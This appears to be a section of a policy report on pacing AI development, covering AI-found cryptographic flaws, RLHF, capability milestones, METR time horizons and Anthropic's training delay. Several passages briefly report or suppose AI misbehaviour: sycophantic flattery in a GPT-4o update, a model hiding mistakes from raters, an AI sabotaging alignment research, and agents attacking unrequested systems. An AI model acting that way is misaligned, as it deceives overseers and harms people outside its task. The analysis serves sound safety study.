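On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government. Both companies will move to newer standards in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, as they had planned. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

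They can move this quickly because replacements already exist. Cryptographers had spent years developing "post-quantum" standards in case someone built a quantum computer powerful enough to break the old ones. The US standards agency NIST called for proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. The new methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that the AI models found. If researchers had started only after this discovery and taken as long, the standards would have been ready in 2034. Preparing for quantum computers thus also protected against a danger that few people expected, which is an argument for funding defences that work against many kinds of attacker.

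New standards need testing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature method that no working system was using. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its standards and could still reject weak candidates.

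The benefit of switching encryption early depends on how long the data must stay secret. Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for ten years, and attackers who store encrypted messages today will be able to read them in eight. Every message sent before the switch will become readable too soon. A clinic that switches in six months exposes six months of messages, while one that takes three years exposes six times as many. Most clinics lack the money and staff that Anthropic and OpenAI have to switch quickly.

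The discovery also raises the question of whether anyone should look for such weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that early searches give defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their argument depends on how soon an adversary would have found the same weaknesses. If an adversary was only months away, the laboratories gave defenders a warning they badly needed. But the ordinary transition might have finished first if an adversary would have taken ten years, and in that case the search created a secret that someone can now steal. Other laboratories' models are improving quickly, so a gap of months seems more likely.

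The laboratories also try to give defenders a head start by controlling who can use a new model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A head start helps only organisations that have someone to install the fixes.

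### Safety research that improves products

Alignment research is the hardest candidate to judge, because a model that does what people want is both safer and easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017 because nobody could write down exactly what people want from an AI.

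Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned out to be very commercially valuable. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The company released ChatGPT later that year, and investment in AI soared. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the race they were worried about. Paul Christiano, who had led some of the early work, replied in 2023 that companies would soon have adopted something similar anyway, and that researchers needed this simple method before they could study harder problems.

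A method that lets a small model outdo one 100 times larger clearly advances capabilities. But if companies would have found it a year later anyway, the early work accounts for only a year of its effects, good and bad. Nielsen counts the method among the kinds of safety that the market supplied. A charity therefore has little reason to fund it today, whether or not the 2017 decision was right.

The method also shows which problems commercial pressure will fix. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users absurdly and they could see it. If a model instead learned to hide its mistakes from the people rating it, its scores would rise and nobody would complain. Research on detecting such deception is less profitable and needs outside money more.

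The present dispute is over whether to use AI for alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team the following year. Supporters argue that companies will use AI for capabilities research anyway, so safety research will fall behind unless it uses AI too. Opponents reply that an AI able to do alignment research could also do capabilities research, and that people might be unable to tell good alignment work from work that only looks good. An AI with bad goals might even produce misleading results deliberately.

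Suppose superintelligence would take another eight years of research at the old pace, and the step risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth with each year's worth of safety work. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast (illustrative speeds), superintelligence arrives in two years, after only four years' worth of safety work. The risk at launch is then 6.6%, compared with 4.3% at the old pace. To bring it down to 4.3%, developers would have to pause for two years while AI-assisted safety research continued. If AI sped up only capabilities research, safety researchers would do just two years' worth of work before launch, and the risk would be 8.1%. Using AI for safety research therefore helps even when AI speeds up capabilities research more, provided that capabilities research would have sped up regardless.

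There is some evidence that AI will help safety research less than capabilities research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. Much of capabilities research has a clear score, such as how fast a training program runs, but nobody can reliably score whether an AI's goals are safe. Safety research would benefit more from AI if more of its questions were turned into tasks that people or computers can check, so this work is worth funding. For example, researchers could hide a bad goal in a test model and see whether an automated researcher finds it.

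### Defensive accelerationism and resilience

Some people doubt that making AI itself safe should be the main aim. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", which means hastening technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software and indoor air cleaning to stop diseases from spreading. He offered this as an alternative both to building AI as fast as possible and to putting one company or government in charge of it. Defences that anyone can use don't require a central authority, and they remain useful if there is one and it turns out to be untrustworthy.

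The approach fails against dangers for which no good defence exists. Nielsen thinks that science may one day produce cheap and simple ways to cause a global catastrophe, some of which no defence could stop. People would have to avoid developing those. A superintelligence might also get past perfect software by persuading or bribing the people who use it. Buterin partly accepted this limit in a 2025 follow-up, where he suggested giving the world the ability to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

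Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making every model safe or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from a criminal with an AI, an AI acting by itself and an ordinary power cut.

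Resilience does well on most of the test. It barely advances capabilities, many of the methods are old, and the benefits are too widely spread for a market to supply enough of it. People disagree about how much risk it removes. Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations will limit how fast AI changes society, which would leave time to recover from each failure and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving no chance to recover. Resilience is therefore most valuable against misuse and the early, limited failures that Carlsmith described. A funder mainly worried about a sudden takeover would do better to spend on alignment and securing model weights.

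## Setting milestones and deciding in advance what they trigger

Several of the choices above depend on events that have not happened yet. For example, a lasting halt to AI development would make enhanced human minds worth a large investment, and a discovery that AI companies were taking important algorithms from brain maps would be a reason to delay the maps. It is usually better to set milestones beforehand, meaning events or indicator levels at which somebody has already agreed to act. A planner who waits for the event before planning a response will lose time, and will have to decide while people who profit from carrying on argue against any change.

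### Working back from the danger

Flood warnings use the same method. If a river is rising by 10 centimetres an hour and a town needs six hours to evacuate, the alarm has to sound when the water is still 60 centimetres below the top of the bank. If someone reads the gauge only every two hours, the alarm level has to be 80 centimetres below the top, because the water can rise another 20 centimetres between readings.

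AI capabilities tend to grow by multiples, so the calculation uses division instead of subtraction:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The lead time is the time needed to prepare the safeguards plus the longest gap between measurements. The planner also has to name an action and someone with the power to take it. For example, "the head of security moves the model's weights to isolated servers within 30 days" is a commitment that can be checked, unlike "the company will take appropriate measures," which doesn't commit anyone to anything.

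Some actions don't need an early trigger. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments can adjust workforce policy after they see effects on jobs, but should base safety and security measures on what models can do. Retraining can still help people after they lose their jobs, but security measures only protect model weights if they are in place before a theft.

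Each route needs its own indicator, since the size of training runs, for instance, does not show how many agents a company is running. The milestones in this table are illustrative:

| Route | Indicator | Milestone | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Computing power of planned training runs | A run ten times larger than any before it | The developer notifies the regulator before starting and tests the model at several points during training |
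| New paradigms | Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | A tenfold fall within six months | The regulator lowers its compute limits |
| Collectives of agents | Gain from adding agents while the model stays the same | A thousand agents do well at open-ended work that defeats one agent | The developer stops running unsupervised groups of that size |
| Recursive self-improvement | How much AI speeds up research | Progress is 1.2 times as fast because of AI | The developer starts preparing safeguards and admits outside assessors |
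| Brain emulation | Accuracy of emulated animals | An emulated mouse that learns as a real one does | Funders reconsider whether to support human emulation |

New paradigms are the hardest to cover, because a single discovery could take the indicator past any trigger without warning.

### Compute, combined scores and the share of research

Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, gives earlier notice than any other indicator because developers know the figure before they start training. Inspectors can also check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a fixed threshold becomes less informative every year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model trained in 2029 with 3.7 × 10²³ operations will match one trained in 2026 with 10²⁵. A regulator could lower the threshold each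 year, but would then have to watch many more developers. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers.

A combined index such as Epoch's is closer to what planners care about, and a developer can't raise it much by preparing for one test. Choosing the trigger level is hard, though, because a score doesn't correspond to any particular ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index. Anyone who had treated a record score as the sign that AI could replace such employees would have raised a false alarm.

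Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator is how much AI accelerates AI research. They suggest, as one possible trigger, that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of that research. This would be an early milestone, because by Amdahl's law automating half of the work can at most double what researchers get done. Doubling it would make overall progress only 1.19 times as fast, given the growth factors used earlier (3.75 a year for computing power and 3 for algorithms) and assuming that labour and computing are equally important for better algorithms.

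It is much less clear what counts as a share of research. Anthropic has already passed 50% measured by merged code, but not by the choice of research directions. A useful milestone would have to specify whether it counts lines of code, hours of work or decisions. Only the laboratories have the data, and Sarma and colleagues warn that each may be reluctant to share it because of competitors and possible regulation.

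### Time horizons

A time horizon has a more intuitive unit. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take this form:

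chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b]

Here b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when a task's length equals the horizon.

A milestone also has to specify the success rate. If b is 1 (an illustrative value), a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of less than seven hours. A milestone that requires 80% success would then come two doublings later than the same milestone at 50%. But the same model would already complete about one in seven tasks that take a person 160 hours, which may be enough for a criminal who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

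Horizons measure how hard tasks are, not how long agents work on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Even a 160-hour horizon would therefore not mean that a model could do a month of an experienced employee's job, which depends on knowing the project and working with other people.

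*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest figures. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the newest models. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the lack of longer tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. It was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. At the current pace, horizons take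 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Anyone who had made that figure a milestone would have found within weeks that the test couldn't reliably measure a horizon that long.

Testing longer tasks is slow and expensive. If five people each spend 160 hours on a task at $100 an hour, one task costs $80,000, and a set of twenty costs $1.6 million (illustrative figures). Testers therefore often have to guess how long people would take. There are also few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range that mattered for an earlier generation of models, so one or two more successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. For commercial reasons, developers also train heavily on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. These make up much of METR's test, so horizons may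 rise faster than general ability.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

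Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, which somewhat supports extrapolating from 27 hours.

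All of these figures are for work with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored arguments worse than people did. A laboratory needs this kind of judgement to automate its research completely, so a planner watching for full automation should track judgement separately.

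### How much warning is left

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous without new safeguards once their horizon reaches 160 hours, or one working month. Growing from 27 hours to 160 takes log₂(160 ÷ 27) = 2.6 doublings, or 9.2 months at 3.6 months each. If testers measure horizons every three months and safeguards take six months to prepare, the lead time needed is nine months. That leaves 0.2 months, or about a week, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation.

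Small changes in the assumptions use up more than that week:

| Assumption | Months until 160 hours | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| The measured horizon is correct | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| The true horizon is twice the measured one | 5.6 | −3.4 |
| The true horizon is half the measured one | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| Unreleased models are three months ahead of public ones | 6.2 | −2.8 |
| Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last | 8.3 | −0.7 |

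If the true horizon is 54 hours, models will reach the dangerous level more than three months before the safeguards are ready. The fourth row matters because METR's 27-hour figure is for public models, while laboratories use stronger ones internally. Subtracting the full three months between tests is somewhat pessimistic, since a model will on average cross the threshold halfway between two tests.

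The trigger formula gives the same answer. With a nine-month lead, the trigger for a danger at a 160-hour horizon is a 28-hour horizon, almost exactly where the best public models are now. To allow for true horizons being twice as long as measured, a planner has to set the trigger at 14 hours, which models passed more than three months ago if they improved at the current pace.

Careless wording can also use up the margin. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's horizon as about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is two months further along the trend than 27 hours.

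Monthly testing would gain two months, and starting work on the safeguards now would gain up to six. Annual testing would be useless because horizons grow tenfold in a year. Testers who found 27 hours at one test would find about 270 at the next, and would have missed the 160-hour milestone. Sarma and colleagues also concluded that annual testing would be useless if progress were rapid.

The 160-hour figure is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because nobody has established which time horizon is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues suggest several triggers, including a model that can complete "multiweek" software projects without help. If that means two weeks, or 80 hours of work, it is only 5.6 months away. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is 22 months away, which would leave more than a year to spare.

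### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has the best-documented milestone for recursive self-improvement. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

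This is far more specific than most corporate promises, but it leaves room for argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability score rose by 10 points a year for a long period, then by 14 for a shorter one, and now rises by 24. If the shorter period counts as "sustained", progress is 1.7 times as fast as before, and Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. If it doesn't count, progress is 2.4 times as fast, and Anthropic has crossed it.

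In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of that report, noted that the company was less confident than before, because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had.

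These answers could differ without anyone being dishonest. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration has a wide margin of error, with the threshold in the middle of it. Mowshowitz records that estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in six weeks, partly because they began to include unreleased models. METR also says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. When an indicator is this noisy, the policy should specify how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before somebody acts. For example, "twice as fast" could mean that the best estimate is 2, or that there is at least a one-in-five chance that the true value has reached 2.

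Delay was as serious a problem as vagueness. METR published its view 113 days after 15 July, and horizons double in about that time. A doubling of progress is also a rather late warning, because Cotra estimates that researchers would by then be working about ten times as fast. A company that wants time to prepare should also set a lower threshold, perhaps a factor of 1.2.

### When a company revises its own thresholds

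Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. There was a good reason for the revision, although moving a threshold as models approach it looks suspicious. METR's review of the February report criticized Anthropic for overlooking the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it, and the July threshold covers that case.

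When a company changes a threshold, outsiders need a way to tell whether the change is an improvement or an evasion. The company could publish its reasons before the next test and keep reporting results against the old threshold for a year. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers can then judge whether the change was justified.

A company can also keep a threshold but weaken the response it triggers. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. A more accurate threshold is of little use if crossing it no longer obliges anyone to stop. But a promise that a company would break under pressure may be worse than none, because governments and rivals might rely on it.

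Self-assessment makes both kinds of change easier. METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. So the company had reached a reasonable conclusion without adequately supporting it, and its next one might be wrong. The August report adds Claude's review of the misalignment chapter, but a review by the developer's own model is hardly independent. Outside evaluators working in the laboratories are a better check, as long as they can publish what they find.

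### Drawing the line in rules and law

Some proposals try to set a threshold without measuring the rate of progress. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Thresholds based on configurations have a practical advantage because developers choose how to set up their systems. For example, a rule could require stronger safeguards wherever an AI can start a training run for its successor without human approval. The developer would know whether the rule applied, and an inspector could check the system's permissions. But a developer could avoid the safeguards by having someone approve 500 requests a day without reading them, so the rule would also need a test of whether reviewers are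 paying attention, such as how often they catch planted errors.

The proposed US law, announced in September, is much broader (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

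The first definition would count much of what researchers call AGI as superintelligence. It does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Under its clause on modification, a legal model could become illegal when an outsider discovered a cheap way to improve it. The second definition describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it, so an agency would have to infer this from lesser abilities.

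The bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits. This is a sensible early warning, since a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, the traits can't serve as a milestone, because the ban would immediately cover existing products. The sponsors may want that, as the bill also pauses advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the dissolution of companies. American courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so vague definitions could make such a ban weaker than its sponsors intend.

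The end of the pause is easier to identify than its cause, because development could resume once the agency was operating with clear rules and a review process. Most milestones for AI specify only when to stop, which leaves a government to negotiate the conditions for resuming while companies are losing money.

### False alarms

Triggers set to go off early will produce false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared the model would be misused, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but some researchers dismissed it as publicity, and false alarms may make people more likely to ignore later warnings.

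Time-horizon figures could lead to a serious mistake. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

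Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because Naam converts scores on a combined index into horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the direction of the gap agrees with Hong's results and with METR's own caution about messy work. The warning time is probably longer than nine months if the danger comes from AI doing a laboratory's everyday research. For danger from tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into computers, the benchmark is the better guide.

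How many false alarms to accept depends on the action. It is worth acting when the chance that the danger is real exceeds this level:

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose that failing to act would cost $80 billion, preparing safeguards needlessly would cost $1 billion, and pausing needlessly would cost $20 billion. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1.2%, and pausing is worthwhile if it exceeds 20%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why one indicator should have several milestones, with cheap actions at the low ones. METR's finding that Anthropic had "plausibly" crossed its threshold would justify preparation on almost any estimate, but might not justify a pause.

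Using several indicators can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of three indicators has a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real danger:

| Act when | False alarm | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator reaches its trigger | 49% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three do | 10% | 10% |
| All three do | 0.8% | 49% |

These figures hold only if the indicators are independent. METR's horizons, Epoch's index and a laboratory's internal benchmarks all rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, and using all three may be little better than using one. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with researchers about which decisions they now leave to AI, would help more. Sarma and colleagues likewise favour combining several imperfect signals over looking for one definitive measure.

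### Fixed triggers or judgement?

Some people would go further and leave the decision to judgement. Fixed triggers in AI have tended to become less useful over time. Tests become too easy for new models within a year or two, developers train on similar tasks, and the most important event may be one that nobody listed. For instance, the weaknesses that AI found in widely used cryptography needed an urgent response whatever the models' time horizons were. An experienced panel could have weighed such a discovery at once, while a company following a list could have continued because no indicator had reached its trigger level.

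The case against relying on judgement is that the people judging usually have something to lose by stopping. A laboratory's managers can always find a reason to call the latest result ambiguous, and with evidence like METR's they will often be right. A trigger chosen before anyone knew whose model would reach it is harder to explain away. It also lets employees and governments know what should happen, so they can object if it doesn't.

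A reasonable compromise is to fix the trigger and the default action but let people use their judgement to override that action. For example, when a model's measured horizon passes 28 hours, a company could be required to restrict internal use of the model after 30 days unless a panel with outside members votes against it and publishes its reasons. Uncertainty would then lead to caution instead of delay, and a false alarm would set the company back a few weeks. The panel could also act before any indicator reached its trigger. Sarma and colleagues propose a weaker rule, under which a trigger requires planners to reassess their assumptions. That is appropriate for a government's long-term plans, but the earlier calculation left only about a week to spare, so a three-month reassessment could make the safeguards almost three months late.

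## Slowing down alone: what one company's delay buys

A company can slow its own work without waiting for a law or a treaty. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate is much shorter than the delay because most of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

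### From a letter to a delay

The delay came after half a year of public statements. In June Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed an open letter, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Critics replied that the signatories'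 employers could simply stop the work themselves.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

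In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 6% to 12% of that time.

### What stopped and what continued

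Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), together with several other measures.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moves from November to January | The first training stage of the next model | Other capabilities research |
| 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier | Use of the new model for capabilities research | The same research with older models, and safety research with the new one |
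| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Wide access for customers | Use inside the company |
| Dozens of technical staff, then over 100 more, move to safety and security | Their work on capabilities | The work of everyone who stays |

Anthropic paused releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, which is separate from its delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the training delay as a delay in releasing a model. The staff moves may be the biggest sacrifice, because several of the most senior capabilities leads are among those moving, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

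The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require. His proposed law would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days, and would let an agency extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Another, simpler explanation is that a legal wait would also delay Anthropic's American rivals, whereas Anthropic loses part of its lead by waiting voluntarily.

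Fourteen days is about enough for one outside evaluation, since METR needs at least one or two weeks. But under the rule, Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and when their training has ended. If a company improved its models in many small steps, few of those steps might trigger a wait.

The embedded evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, have roughly the same access as employees, so they can check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. They don't slow anything down themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, those redactions covered much of the key evidence.

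### How six weeks becomes two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A much simpler calculation shows why the number is so small. During the delay, researchers continue to look for better algorithms, but they do so without the help of the next model. The time lost therefore depends on how much that model would have helped:

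time lost = length of delay × (1 − pace without the new model ÷ pace with it)

If research runs at twice its old pace and the next model would raise that to 2.12 times, a 42-day delay sets research back by 42 × (1 − 2 ÷ 2.12) = 2.4 days. The table varies the assumptions, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Time lost |
|---|---|
| The next model raises the pace from 2 to 2.12 | 2.4 days |
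| It raises the pace from 2 to 2.5 | 8.4 days |
| It raises the pace from 2 to 3 | 14 days |
| All capabilities research stops for six weeks | 42 days |
| The next model is itself the first dangerous one, and nothing speeds up its training | 42 days |

The calculation assumes that Anthropic catches up once training begins, which is plausible because a run that starts in January can use newer algorithms and more chips. At the growth rate used earlier (11.25-fold a year), effective compute rises by about a third in six weeks, which is the overhang problem on a small scale. The calculation also leaves out other companies. If another company would have reached the same capability ten days after Anthropic, a delay at Anthropic could postpone its arrival in the world by at most ten days.

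Waiting periods do better in the AI Futures Project's model because they act directly on the feedback from AI to AI research, and do so again with every new model. Here are its median estimates for three policies:

| Policy | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
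| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing | About a year later for the intelligence explosion as a whole | |

The second row generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which calls it a rough estimate. A limit on computing has a larger effect than a waiting period because it also reduces the number of experiments. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland rates limits on computing as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, since a limit works immediately and a wait has more effect later. Amodei is open to limits on computing but prefers to block the training or use of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, because that would give companies a reason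 to build safer models.

All these estimates depend on forecasts that a single assumption can change substantially. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI improves only slowly at judging whether an experimental result will matter in the real world. This moved the forecast date for AI outperforming top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is larger than the effect of any policy in the table.

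### Calendar time and useful time

Anthropic wanted the delay mainly so that it could protect the next model's weights and improve the model's alignment, both of which are easier to do before training than afterwards. The deadline for this work is the start of training, so the delay gives staff the full six weeks. Work on a general theory of how to control a superintelligence gains only two or three days, because its deadline is the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

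Useful time is the amount of safety work that people can finish before the relevant deadline, and a company can increase it without delaying anything. Suppose a company has 200 people working on safety. Postponing dangerous capabilities by three working days gives them 600 extra person-days. If the company instead moves 100 capabilities researchers to safety for six months, or about 125 working days, it gains 12,500 person-days. Even if the newcomers are half as productive, that is about ten times the gain from the delay. Judging by these illustrative numbers, Anthropic's staff moves will probably do more for long-term safety research than the pretraining delay.

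A company can also gain a lot of calendar time while moving little of its computing to safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%. Most of the freed computing goes to serving customers, and research on other subjects, including safety, rises only from 4% to 11%. The company would still need enough safety researchers and ideas to use the extra time.

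To use a gap well, safety researchers need several things, most of which an outsider with enough access could check:

| What safety work needs | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| A model worth studying | Whether safety researchers could use the newest model during the wait |
| Computing power | Chip-hours spent on safety before and during the delay |
| People who know the work | How many staff moved, for how long, and what they worked on |
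| Experiments that are ready to run | Whether the plans existed before the delay began |
| Influence over the next model | Whether any finding changed the training plan or the start date |

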